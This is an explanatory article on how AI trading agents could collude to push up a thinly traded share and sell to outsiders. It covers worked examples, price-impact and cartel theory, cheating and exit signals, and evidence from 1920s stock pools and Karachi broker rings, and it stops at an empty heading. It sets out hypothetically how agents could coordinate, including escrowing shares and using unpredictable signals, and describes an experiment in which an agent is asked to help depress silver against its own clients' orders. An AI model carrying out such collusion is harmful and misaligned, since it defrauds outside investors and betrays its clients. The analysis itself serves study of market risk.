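# Collusion among AI trading agents to push up a share price and sell together

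## What the scheme is and what it is compared with

Collusion among AI trading agents to push up a share price is a form of market manipulation. Several agents, each working for a different client, together buy shares in the same company, raise the price, and sell to outsiders at an agreed time. A trading agent is software that decides on and places trades without the client approving each one. The client is the person or firm whose money the agent trades and whose interests it should serve.

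Agents of this kind reached ordinary investors in 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the US broker Robinhood opened them in September to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts also discusses a hypothetical case in which agents confer and move together into or out of an asset. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has since warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders think agentic trading is still a long way off. They point to the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

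### Ten agents and one share

Suppose that ten people each have a trading agent, and that the agents can exchange messages. They settle on the share of a small company, which trades at $2.00. On an ordinary day about 40,000 of its shares change hands. (The company and all the figures are imaginary.)

The agents begin by buying 200,000 shares over two weeks, in small orders at an average price of $2.10, for a total of $420,000. The people who sell to them gain slightly, because without the agents they would have got about $2.00 a share. The ten clients have gained nothing yet. They hold as many shares as normally trade in five days, and few people want the shares, so they could not sell quickly without a loss.

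The agents then stop hiding their purchases and push up the price by buying another 50,000 shares in conspicuous bursts, at an average of $2.60, for $130,000. They aim to attract followers, who are outside traders who buy because the price has risen or because others recommend the share. Economists call those who chase prices positive-feedback investors. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presents research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. In the example, the followers' buying raises the price to $3.20, and for the moment everyone who holds the share has a paper profit. If no followers come, the group has spent a total of $550,000 on shares that it can sell only by pushing the price back down.

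The exit signal is the event, message or price at which the members have agreed, or learned, to sell. Here it is a price of $3.20. The signal strongly affects how the members divide the gains. There are not enough buyers at $3.20 for 250,000 shares, so an agent that sells shortly before the signal gets a better price at the expense of the other nine.

In the sale, the group's own orders drive the price from $3.20 down to $2.20. The group receives $2.70 a share on average, or $675,000, and makes $125,000 before fees. This profit is split unevenly among the ten clients. Each agent holds 25,000 shares that cost $2.20 on average. If the price falls evenly and the agents sell one after another, the first makes about 95 cents a share and the last about 5 cents. The price then drifts back to $2.00, with the following result.

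| Party | What it did | Result with the price back at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| People who sold to the group | Sold 250,000 shares at an average of $2.20 | $50,000 better off than if they had held on |
| The ten clients | Bought at an average of $2.20, sold at $2.70 | $125,000 gain |
| People who bought from the group | Bought 250,000 shares at an average of $2.70 | $175,000 loss |

The gains and the loss cancel out because the scheme adds nothing to the company's value. Whether a result like this would occur in a real market depends mainly on how far the group's buying moves the price compared with its selling, and on how many followers buy in between.

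### How orders move a price

A share's price is the price of the latest trade. Most exchanges arrange trades through an order book, a running list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that such an exchange processes each order the instant it arrives. The best-priced standing offer trades first, and if several offers have the same price, the oldest of them trades first. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell.

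Suppose the book holds 3,000 shares for sale at $2.00, another 3,000 at $2.04 and another 3,000 at $2.10. An order to buy 8,000 takes all the shares at the two lower prices and 2,000 at $2.10. The buyer pays $2.04 on average, but the latest price, which everybody sees, is now $2.10. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without much price impact. If the book had held 100,000 shares at $2.00, the same order would not have moved the price, which is why a group with limited money would choose a thinly traded share.

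Prices also move because of what other traders infer. Many markets have market makers, firms that quote prices for both buying and selling and earn the spread between them. Aldridge summarises Kyle's classic 1985 model, in which a trader with private information hides orders among those of uninformed traders and the market maker sets prices from the total flow of orders. The market maker cannot tell which traders are informed, so it raises its price when buying is heavy. A colluding group's buying has the same effect, even if the group knows nothing about the company. Ten accounts that buy separately may look more convincing than one account that buys ten times as much, because they resemble ten independent opinions.

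### Two kinds of trading agent

Automated trading is decades older than trading agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes the two by how much the designer fixes in advance. Traditional systems run predefined strategies through rule-based engines, while agents combine several tasks in one decision process. The paper predicts that most institutions will limit agents to "bounded autonomy", where they prepare orders but do not start large-scale trading on their own. If that is right, the ten-agent scenario is more likely among individual investors and small firms than inside large banks.

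A reinforcement-learning trader observes the market, usually as numbers such as recent prices and its own holdings, then buys, sells or waits, and receives a reward, usually its profit. Over many rounds, it learns to choose the actions that earned higher rewards more often. Q-learning, a common version, keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action in each situation. Such a trader can manipulate a market without having any concept of manipulation. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites earlier work by Byrd in which a sufficiently capable trader of this kind could inadvertently learn spoofing, the placing of orders meant to mislead other traders, because spoofing earned the most.

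A language-model trader takes its decisions from a large language model, which reads and writes text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the decision as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

On each trading day, the agent π receives a market snapshot m (prices, volume and technical indicators) and a text x (news, social media posts and company data). It returns an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, a price tp at which to take a profit, and a stop-loss sl, the level at which it sells automatically to limit a loss. Wang and Saxena's agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to the model GPT-4o-mini. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more elaborate systems, which add a memory of past trades and separate steps for reasoning and for routing orders.

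The ability to handle text matters a good deal for collusion, because a language-model trader can read and write invitations to join a scheme. A reinforcement-learning trader can respond only to what its designers let it observe, which is often just prices and trades. The formula also includes a take-profit price, which can act as an exit signal. Ten agents that set the same take-profit price will all try to sell when the market reaches it, even if they exchange no messages at that moment.

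### What it takes from a cartel and from a pump-and-dump

A price cartel is a group of firms that should compete but instead agree to charge more. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists cartels and price-fixing among the standard examples of collusion. A cartel works only while its members keep their prices up. Each could win customers by undercutting the rest, so the members have to watch one another and deter cheating, for example by threatening a price war.

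The ten agents have the same problem in another form. Each must hold off selling, and an agent cheats by selling early. But a cartel can earn profits every month for years, so a member that cheats today has future profits to lose. The trading group earns nearly all its profit in a single sale, after which it has nothing left to withhold from a cheat unless it plans to repeat the scheme with another share. The group must also buy the shares it later sells, at prices that its own purchases raise, while a cartel of manufacturers has no comparable cost.

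*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation* defines a pump-and-dump as a scheme in which someone who already owns a security makes false or exaggerated claims that push up its price, and then sells. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) cites a study of cryptocurrency pump-and-dumps by Xu and Livshits, who found coordinated price inflation followed by a rapid collapse and losses for late buyers. As in the ten-agent scheme, the profit comes from outsiders who pay more than the asset is worth.

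The scheme differs from a pump-and-dump in two main ways. First, ten agents with ten clients can betray one another, while a pump-and-dump can have a single promoter with no partners to worry about. Second, the usual pump-and-dump depends on statements, but the ten agents can mislead the public through their trades alone, because an outsider who sees a rising price and heavy volume concludes that other people have found a reason to buy. This matters for detection, since there may be no false claim to find. Language-model agents could also promote the shares they trade, as agents do in a simulated market that *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes.

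### Three routes to the same trades

Suppose an exchange's records show that ten accounts bought the same share over the same two weeks and sold it in the same hour. An investigator could not establish from those records alone that anybody had agreed to anything.

The agents may have engaged in explicit collusion, which is coordination through communication and agreement. One agent proposes which share to buy and the price at which to sell it, and the others accept.

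The agents may instead have arrived at tacit collusion, in which each cooperates because of how the others react, without any agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from an online marketplace. Agents that set prices for rival sellers are not told to collude, but over many rounds each observes that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Each separately concludes that cutting prices is unprofitable, and prices go up. Traders could collude in a similar way through a price-trigger strategy, in which each cooperates, here by holding its shares, until the price crosses a threshold, and then punishes the others by trading aggressively. A sudden fall in the price suggests that a member of the group has started to sell, but the seller may equally be an outsider who knows nothing about the group.

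The ten may instead be correlated agents, which trade alike without coordinating because they share a model, data or instructions. In that case, all ten bought after reading the same article, and all ten follow the same rule about when to take a profit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that common models and data sources can produce correlated behaviour across institutions. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports a warning from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

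The boundaries between these routes are not always sharp. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes collusion as generally secretive cooperation at the expense of others. The usual test for explicit collusion is whether the parties communicate, but the report notes that this test may fail for agents whose communication looks very different from human communication, and that two agents' decisions can also become correlated through a common cause. In a simulation that *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies as tacit collusion, three agents raised prices step by step, with one testing a higher price and the others following. However, the agents coordinated through a message channel, which makes the collusion explicit by the usual test.

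### Whose agents they are

Who supplies the agents partly determines how likely each route is. In the simplest arrangement, the ten clients use ten separate vendors with different models. Robinhood's customers could do this from May 2026, when the company let them connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account, according to CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*. Agents from separate vendors need some way to find one another and agree, or enough shared experience to learn how the others react. Each agent's client would also gain if that agent sold first.

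Separate vendors may, however, build on one underlying model. Much of the decision-making behind what clients see as ten brands then comes from one source, and the agents may choose the same trade without ever communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes a further possibility, somewhere between tacit collusion and correlation. An agent that faces a close copy of itself may reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate without any promise or threat. Ten such agents might each hold their shares until the exit price because each assumes that the other nine are reasoning the same way.

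Using different models offers less protection against this than one might expect. Klement argues in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that models from different makers tend to give the same investment answer because they work from the same data. He also reports a simulation in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a stock. The more capable models changed their answers less when the facts about the stock changed. This result is about how each model responds to different inputs, so it only indirectly supports his claim that different models agree.

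In the remaining arrangement, one vendor serves many clients. Robinhood now does this with its own agents, which customers can run on a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. If a vendor centrally directed ten of its clients' accounts, it would look more like a single manipulator with ten accounts than a cartel, and no participant could cheat by selling early. The incentive to sell early would return if each agent acted only for its own client.

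A vendor with many thousands of clients could also have some clients in the group and others among its victims. The ten agents would push up the price, and the vendor's other agents would notice the rise and buy. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that AI traders in simulated markets strongly expected recent price movements to continue and acted on those expectations very consistently. Part of the $125,000 gain in the example would then come from the vendor's other clients.

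*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar conflict, but with a falling rather than a rising price. The agent plays a silver trader at Deutsche Bank with instructions to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. A trader at another bank asks it to help push the silver price down. The agent's desk holds stop-loss orders from two of its own clients, one for 300,000 ounces at 20 cents below the market price and one for 200,000 ounces at 25 cents below. If the agent helps to push the price down by 25 cents, it forces both clients to sell.

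Clients inside a successful group have little reason to object because, as *Risks and Controls* points out, collusion also pays the people behind the agents. Clients outside the group may never learn that it existed, since their account statements would show only that their agent bought a rising share shortly before it fell.

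## When joint buying and selling pays, and why members cheat

Traders whose own orders push a price up and then down again can still make a profit under particular conditions, the most important being that outsiders buy in the meantime. Economists have studied such trading since at least the early 1990s. Most of this work deals with human traders or cartels of firms, so applying it to software agents takes some inference.

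### Manipulation by trading alone

*Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) distinguishes manipulation by action, by information and by trade. Manipulation by action changes what a company is worth or seems to be worth. For example, a manager could sell the firm's shares short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) and then close a factory. Manipulation by information means spreading falsehoods, as in a pump-and-dump. Manipulation by trade uses only buying and selling. An earlier working paper by Allen and Gale, *Stock Price Manipulation*, points out that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 banned managers from selling their own firm's shares short and anyone from releasing false information about a firm. Manipulation by trade remained to be examined, and it is what the ten agents do if they make no public claims.

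An obvious objection to this strategy is that a manipulator's own purchases raise the price he pays and his sales lower the price he receives, so on average he should buy high and sell low (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006, *Stock Market Manipulations*).

Suppose a share costs $10, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent, while every 1,000 sold lower it by one cent. Ten agents buy 10,000 shares each. Together they lift the price to $11 and pay $10.50 per share on average. If nobody else trades, selling all their shares pushes the price back to $10, and they receive $10.50 per share on average. They make no profit on the trades and lose what they paid in fees.

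Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a trader who knows exactly how orders move the price but has no view on what the asset is worth. The trader makes a round trip, a series of orders that buy and sell equal amounts of the asset. Each order has a permanent effect on later prices and may also have a temporary effect on its own price alone. They define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They show that if price impact does not change over time, manipulation is impossible only when the permanent effect is linear, so that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far.

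The proof constructs a profitable round trip for every other case. Suppose that one order for 10,000 shares moved the price further than ten orders for 1,000 each. A trader could then buy through a run of large orders and sell through a longer run of small ones, which would lower the price by less than the purchases had raised it. Linearity rules out manipulation if purchases and sales also have equal and opposite effects and the trader pays at least half of the permanent price change on each order. The ten agents pay exactly half, 50 cents of a $1 rise, so they break even before fees.

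A manipulator would look for a market where one of the theorem's assumptions fails, such as the assumption that price impact stays the same over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which the price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for every share bought in the first two periods, but trades in the third period do not move it. A trader who buys five shares in each of the first two periods pays $15 and then $20 a share. He sells all ten at $20 in the third and makes $25, without any followers. A group would therefore want to buy while the stock is illiquid and sell once it has become liquid. The reverse order does not work, since sales in an illiquid market depress the price too far.

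Purchases may also move prices further than sales do. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, reason that buyers can usually choose when to trade, and tend to cluster at times when they are unlikely to be trading against someone better informed. A purchase at any other time therefore looks like the work of an informed trader. Sellers often need cash at once, so a sale is weaker evidence that the trader is well informed. If sales in the example moved the price by only 0.8 cents per 1,000 shares, the group's sale would take it from $11 to $10.20, at an average of $10.60, and each agent would make $1,000. But the evidence is mixed. Huberman and Stanzl cite several studies in which large purchases had the greater impact and others in which large sales did.

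### Why outsiders buy

Huberman and Stanzl treat other people's orders as random, averaging zero and unaffected by what the trader does. But followers buy in response to the group's buying. There are two explanations for this, and only one requires the followers to make a mistake.

Allen and Gale show that even when everybody is rational, a trader with no information can make a profit as long as investors attach some probability to his being informed. Investors cannot tell whether a large buyer has learned that the company is undervalued or about to receive a takeover bid, or is a manipulator. Suppose, using invented figures, that three in four large buyers of a quiet share know that it is worth $14, while the fourth knows nothing and the share is worth $10. An investor should then be willing to pay up to $13. A manipulator who bought at $10.50 can sell at a good profit, provided that his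 selling does not reveal him as a manipulator first. If only one large buyer in twenty were informed, the same investor would pay no more than $10.20 and the manipulator would lose money. On this account, manipulation by trade can be profitable only while it is fairly rare.

Aggarwal and Wu extend the argument to investors who actively look for signs of inside knowledge. These "information seekers" observe past prices and volumes and hear rumours, but do not know who is buying or selling. In the model, having more of them can make a market easier to manipulate, contrary to what one would expect. They compete with one another for shares, which raises the manipulator's profit and can make prices less accurate. Trading agents that scan the market for unusual buying would play the same part, although Aggarwal and Wu did not have software in mind.

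The other explanation relies on positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) argues that a speculator may profit by buying before these investors do. The speculator's purchase raises the price, which draws them in, and the speculator then sells to them. The paper disputes the common view that rational speculators calm a market by trading against other people's errors.

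Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a form that makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Good news worth Φ dollars a share arrives at date 1. At date 2 the feedback investors buy b shares for every dollar by which the price rose at date 1. The other traders sell a shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds the true value, where a is larger than b. The share was worth v before the news. Speculators who understand all this bring the price at date 1 straight to the level p that it will have at date 2, so demand equals supply when

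b(p − v) = a(p − v − Φ), which gives p = v + Φ · a / (a − b).

If v is $10, the news is worth $1 and b is half of a, the price rises to $12, although the share is worth only $11. Without speculators, the price would have risen only to $11. The speculators can cause this without any agreement, because each acts separately on what it expects the feedback investors to do. A price spike of this kind is therefore poor evidence of collusion.

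The result depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date and let the feedback investors respond only to the latest price change. By the final date, the feedback investors no longer respond to the earlier rise. The price never exceeds $11 with speculators, but it overshoots without them. A manipulating group would face the same constraint, since followers who respond only to recent rises will no longer be buying if the group waits too long to sell.

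Sophisticated outsiders who realise that the price is too high could spoil the scheme by selling short, but they may hesitate. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, argue that traders will wait for a good moment to act on a mispricing when holding a position costs money and they do not know when their peers will act.

### What the group gains and what one member gains by selling first

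Now suppose that followers buy 100,000 shares after the group has finished buying, which lifts the price from $11 to $12. The group then sells its 100,000 shares at an average of $11.50, which brings the price back to $11. Each agent makes $1 a share, or $10,000. If the followers later give up and sell as well, they drive the price back to $10 and lose $100,000 between them, the same amount the group gained.

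With linear impact, the group's total profit before costs is the price impact per share times the number of shares the group holds times the number the followers buy. The group controls its own holding but not how much the followers buy. Each 1,000 shares the followers buy add one cent to the profit on every share the group holds, so if fees and the spread cost ten cents a share, the first 10,000 only cover those costs.

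The figure of $10,000 each is based on the ten agents selling together and all getting the same average price. An agent that sells just before the others pushes the price down from $12.00 to $11.90 and gets an average of $11.95 a share. The other nine then sell as the price falls from $11.90 to $11.00.

| Case | Average purchase price | Average sale price | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No followers | $10.50 | $10.50 | $0 |
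| Followers buy 100,000 shares, all ten agents sell together | $10.50 | $11.50 | $10,000 |
| Same followers, the agent that sells first | $10.50 | $11.95 | $14,500 |
| Same followers, each of the other nine | $10.50 | $11.45 | $9,500 |

The agent that cheats earns 45% more, while each of the others earns only 5% less. If the agents sell one after another, the first makes $14,500, the second $13,500 and so on down to $5,500 for the last.

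An agent can also sell before the followers have finished buying. Once they have bought 60,000 shares, the price is $11.60, and an agent that sells alone gets $11.55 on average and makes $10,500, which is more than it would make by waiting for the joint sale. The other agents can do the same calculation. If all ten expect to sell at that point, they will make only $6,000 each, and one that sells alone earlier, when the followers have bought 30,000 shares, will make $7,500. If all ten move to that earlier point, they will make $3,000 each, and one that sells before any follower has bought will make $4,500.

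At every stage, an agent gains by selling slightly before the others, so sales move earlier until all ten are trying to sell at $11, with no followers and no profit. Agents that foresee this have no reason to buy. This conclusion is inferred from the example, and it assumes that every member can predict the followers' purchases and that the followers stop buying once most of the group has sold, because the rising price was what attracted them. It also leaves out anything that might keep an agent from selling early, such as the hope of joining another scheme.

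### What an exit signal solves

An exit signal prevents honest mistakes, such as an agent taking an ordinary dip for the start of the sale, but it gives agents no reason to wait for the signal before selling.

The most useful theory here, *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), concerns bubbles that nobody planned. Enthusiastic investors keep a share's price growing faster than its value. Professional traders discover one after another that the price is too high, but none of them knows whether they were among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts when a certain fraction of them has sold, or at a maximum age if that never happens. Only that fraction can sell before the crash. If more try to sell at the moment the bubble bursts, a random selection of orders gets the price from before the crash and the rest get the price after it.

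Each trader compares the return from staying with the risk of being caught. It sells when

h > (g − r) / β,

where h is the chance, as the trader sees it, that the bubble bursts in the next short period, g is the growth rate of the price, r is the interest rate, and β is the fraction of the price that would vanish in a crash. If the price grows 2% a day faster than money in the bank and a crash would wipe out 20% of it, the trader stays in until it puts the daily risk of a crash above 10%.

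If all the traders knew the date of the crash, each would plan to sell just before it. That selling would bring the crash forward, so each would plan to sell earlier still, and the bubble would never form. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the traders do not know the date, so they cannot work backwards from it and a bubble can form. Their uncertainty about one another lets them all profit for a while at the expense of the enthusiastic investors, and the bubble shrinks towards zero as that uncertainty does.

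This makes a conspiracy harder to sustain. Ten agents that have told one another their plans are close to the case in which everyone knows the date. If they agree to exit at $12, or to sell at three o'clock on Friday, each can plan to sell before the others. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, dates that everyone can foresee have no effect on when traders sell.

Unexpected events can trigger a joint sale. Abreu and Brunnermeier show this by adding random signals that carry no information about the asset's value, and studying an equilibrium in which every trader expects the others to sell when a signal arrives. If too few traders have received the signal, the sale fails, those who sold buy back their shares, and the bubble is temporarily stronger. A sudden fall in the price can also serve as a signal, and may lead to either a crash or a rebound.

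A trading group could copy this with a message sent at a moment its members cannot predict. They would then have no known deadline to beat, although they might still sell early if they thought the message was close. But the sender can sell before sending it, and the other members would still race to sell once it arrives. In the example, the first to sell receives $9,000 more than the last. The members could avoid the race by selling through a single account and dividing the proceeds equally, but they would have to hand over control of their shares beforehand.

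### How cartels deal with cheats

Members of sellers' cartels are also tempted to cheat, yet some cartels survive, so cartel theory is the natural place to look for a remedy. George Stigler raised the problem of imperfect monitoring in 1964. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) explain that in the setting he described, firms' sales quantities are public but their prices are private. A firm can therefore offer secret discounts, which its partners have to infer from the sales they lose.

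*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which every firm sees the market price but not how much the other firms produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced more than its share, or only that demand fell. The paper shows how the cartel could still deter cheating with a price-trigger strategy. When the price falls below a set threshold, the firms punish possible cheating by competing for several periods, then go back to restricting their output.

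The firms sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated, because if they excused every low price as bad luck, members could cheat without being punished. These wars cost the members money, but they accept them because there would be no cartel profits without the threat of a price war.

Trading agents are in a similar position to Green and Porter's firms because they see the price but not who is selling. The theory also suggests that large groups do badly. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) works out the best threshold and length of punishment. Even with these, the firms generally produce more than would maximise their joint profit. As the number of firms grows, their total output rises towards what they would produce if each chose its own quantity independently.

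### Punishing a member that has already sold

The threat of a price war can deter a firm from cheating because the firm still wants to sell next month. It doesn't deter an agent that sells at $11.95, because that agent already has its money and holds no shares. The other nine can respond by selling at once, but this hurts only themselves, and they were about to do it anyway. The nearer the price gets to its peak, the more an agent can gain by cheating and the less future cooperation it puts at risk. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) also names weak punishment as one of two basic obstacles to coordinated bubbles. The other is that members no longer want to follow the plan once a large bubble has formed.

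Suppose, then, that the group intends to repeat the scheme with other shares and will expel any member it catches. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A cheat gains $4,500 now and gives up $10,000 in every later round, so cheating does not pay if

4,500 ≤ 10,000 · δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 31%. If the group could identify cheats with certainty, even a modest prospect of further schemes would be enough to keep it together.

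The agents cannot identify cheats, however, if they see only prices, because an outsider's sale of 10,000 shares lowers the price by the same ten cents. Suppose that on the day of the exit, outsiders' net orders differ from what the group expected by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30,000 shares, enough to move the price by 30 cents. Suppose also that the group disbands for good if the price falls short of its expected level by more than a set amount, the trigger. With a trigger of ten cents, the group would disband after 37% of honest rounds and 50% of rounds with a cheat. That difference is too small to deter anyone, even if nothing else limited the number of rounds. With a trigger of 40 cents, about the best available with these figures, the group would disband after 9% of honest rounds and 16% of rounds with a cheat. This deters cheating only if δ is at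 least 94%.

These calculations apply Green and Porter's idea to invented numbers, and other numbers would give other thresholds. More generally, cooperation becomes much harder when members have to infer cheating from a noisy price. Thinly traded shares suit such a group, but outsiders can easily move their prices too.

A trading group is also less likely than a cartel to be able to repeat its scheme, because each scheme leaves its followers with losses, and they may be slower to chase the next rise. If the members know which scheme will be their last, they have nothing to lose by cheating in it. That removes the penalty for cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier scheme.

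### What changes when the members are software

None of these theories was written with software agents in mind, and the following points are inferences from them.

Speed both helps and hinders collusion. Fast agents can all sell within moments of a signal, which leaves little time for outsiders to react or for a member to reconsider. But an exchange processes orders one at a time, so one of the ten is always first. A few thousandths of a second can decide which agent gets the best price, while among people even a few seconds might not, so a client with a faster connection would have an advantage in every round.

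Repeated dealings are easier for software. Agents can run many schemes in many shares, keep complete records of past prices, and calculate how likely it is that cheating caused a particular price fall. The price trigger requires a high chance of another round, which a group could have if it ran fifty small schemes a year. More rounds also give members more data, so they may find convincing evidence of cheating in a pattern of losses over thirty schemes that they could not find in one.

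Identical design could remove the incentive to sell early. If ten copies of one program each predict that the others will make the same choice, they would compare all selling early, worth $6,000 each, with all selling later, worth $10,000 each, and they would wait. This works only as long as the copies behave alike. Different client instructions, different cash balances or a delayed price feed could be enough to make them choose differently.

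The most direct solution is for the clients to place their shares under the control of a program that sells only when the signal comes and divides the proceeds equally. No member could then sell those shares first, and the group would not need to punish anyone. The program also carries out the sale without a court, whereas members who signed a contract could hardly ask a court to enforce an agreement to manipulate a price. Members could still cheat with shares the program does not control. For example, a member could buy another 10,000 shares through a separate account and sell them just before the signal.

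Adding members makes cheating more profitable per share and harder to notice. If n agents divide the 100,000 shares equally, the first to sell gains an extra 50 · (1 − 1/n) cents a share. This gain is zero for a single owner, 25 cents for two members, 45 cents for ten, and 49.5 cents for a hundred. With a hundred members holding 1,000 shares each, one member's early sale moves the price by only one cent. Porter's result for cartels is consistent with this.

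Easy entry to the market is a related problem. Suppose an eleventh agent learns of the plan, buys 10,000 shares before the group does, and sells them just before the group sells. It buys at $10.05 on average and sells at $12.05, so it makes $20,000. The group has to buy at higher prices, and each member makes $9,000 instead of $10,000. The group cannot expel an agent that never joined. An expelled member may also be able to return under another name if opening an account is quick and nobody checks who is behind it.

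Finally, each agent is supposed to serve its own client. Holding the shares for the group costs that client $4,500 if the agent could have sold first, and may cost more if another agent sells before it. Unless the client expects to profit from later schemes, the agent that serves its client best is the most likely to cheat. A client can also upset the plan unintentionally, by ordering a sale to raise cash or by having set a stop-loss that an ordinary dip triggers. The other nine agents would see only that the price had fallen.

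## What real markets show: stock pools, broker rings, bots and today's agents

American investors in the 1920s could stop one another from selling early by handing control of the shares to a single manager. They formed stock pools, agreements (often written) that authorised the manager to trade one company's shares for a set period. The members then divided the profit or loss.

### The American stock pools

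A US Senate committee investigated the pools between 1932 and 1934 and concluded that they were attempts to manipulate prices. Its findings helped bring about the American laws against manipulation. Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004), in *Market Manipulation*, contrast two accounts of what the pools did. In the better-known one, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised, a pool bought heavily and visibly until the public joined in, and then sold to the public. In the other, which comes from some writers of the period, the members looked for undervalued shares and bought them quietly, hoping to profit when the price rose to its proper level.

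To test these accounts, Jiang and colleagues collected daily prices and trading volumes from old newspapers. They found starting dates in the National Archives for 55 pools from 1928 and 1929, about half of the 107 the Senate had named. They then compared the stock each pool traded with others in the same industry.

The price rises were small. From five trading days before the agreement to two days after it, the pool shares gained about 4% more than their industries, and most of this gain remained a month later. Shares in the ten pools with the heaviest trading gained about 11% over the month. The pools also chose shares that were easy to trade, which had gone without a trade on 6% of days before the pool began, against 19% for comparable companies. A manipulator would prefer a thinly traded share, while someone with private information can hide their trades more easily in a heavily traded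 one.

Shares whose companies were not issuing new stock at the time of the pool lost 38.4% on average between September 1929 and the end of 1939, about the same as their industries (38.3%). If the pools had pushed prices too high, these shares should have fallen further than others in the crash and the Depression. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence fits informed trading and that the pools did not harm public investors. They consider only one of the 55 pools, Studebaker, a strong candidate for manipulation, and even that case is doubtful because the company later went bankrupt for other reasons.

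The ten-year comparison is too imprecise to show whether a 4% rise later reversed. Results for individual shares ranged from a total loss to a gain of 400%, so the average has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The short-run evidence is better, since prices did not fall back while the pools were presumably selling. But the Senate never obtained full records of the pools' trades, so Jiang and colleagues had to infer from trading volume when the pools bought and sold.

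Informed trading can also hurt people. At least 12 of the 55 pools included an officer or director of the company whose shares they traded. One pool bought shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) shortly before the public learned of RCA's merger talks. If the pool's members knew about the talks, the people who sold to them got too low a price.

### Brokers in Karachi

The evidence from Pakistan is stronger because it shows which broker made each trade. *Unchecked Intermediaries* (Khwaja and Mian, 2004) uses almost 2.2 million records of daily purchases and sales by all 147 brokers on the Karachi Stock Exchange, covering 648 stocks from December 1998 to August 2001.

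The records do not name the brokers' clients, so Khwaja and Mian had to work out who was trading for himself. A broker with many independent clients will usually buy some shares of a company and sell a different number on the same day. One who only buys, only sells, or buys and sells exactly the same number is probably acting for himself or for a few people who are working together. They call such trades "principal" trades and calculate, for each broker and share:

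PRIN = (number of days on which the broker made a principal trade) / (number of days on which the broker traded the share)

A broker with a PRIN of 1 earned an annual return about 48 percentage points higher than the clients of a broker with a PRIN close to 0. The gap is 72 to 89 points if the brokers traded partly with borrowed money, as the exchange allowed. The brokers' extra return came from outside investors, because one side's trading gain is the other side's loss.

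Khwaja and Mian then compared prices by who was trading. When brokers with a high PRIN were on both sides of the market, the price was on average 5% below its normal level. When outsiders were on both sides, it was 6% above. Shares that the principal brokers had traded among themselves one week beat the market by 0.12% the next, while shares that outsiders had traded among themselves trailed it by 0.20%. The effects were larger in the final week of a period of such trading, at 0.56% and 0.64%, but nobody could have traded on this because the final week can be identified only afterwards.

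We would expect this pattern if the brokers passed shares back and forth to raise the price, then sold to the investors attracted by the rise. Brokers with inside information could also earn high returns, but they would have little reason to keep switching between buying and selling. Trading among several principal brokers also predicted later returns, while the trades of a single principal broker did not, which supports the idea that they acted as a group.

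The study does not show that the brokers had an agreement. They may have learned to cooperate without talking, or one investor may have placed orders through several brokers, which would look the same in the records.

Conditions in Karachi were good for a lasting ring. A newcomer could become a broker only by buying an existing licence, brokers held most of the seats on the exchange's board, and the authorities hardly ever prosecuted a broker. Most brokers who traded as principals in one part of the period also did so in the others, so they could expect to deal with the same people for years. The threat of exclusion can't deter cheating without that expectation, and ten agents on a public exchange would have much less reason to hold it.

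Khwaja and Mian estimate that about $100 million a year passed from outside investors to the brokers, or 44% of the brokers' total earnings. They also describe this as about 10% of the market's value, but they give that value as about $10 billion, which would make it 1%. The brokers' advantage was just as large in the biggest tenth of shares as in the whole market, so weak enforcement may matter as much as thin trading.

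### Cases that reached the authorities

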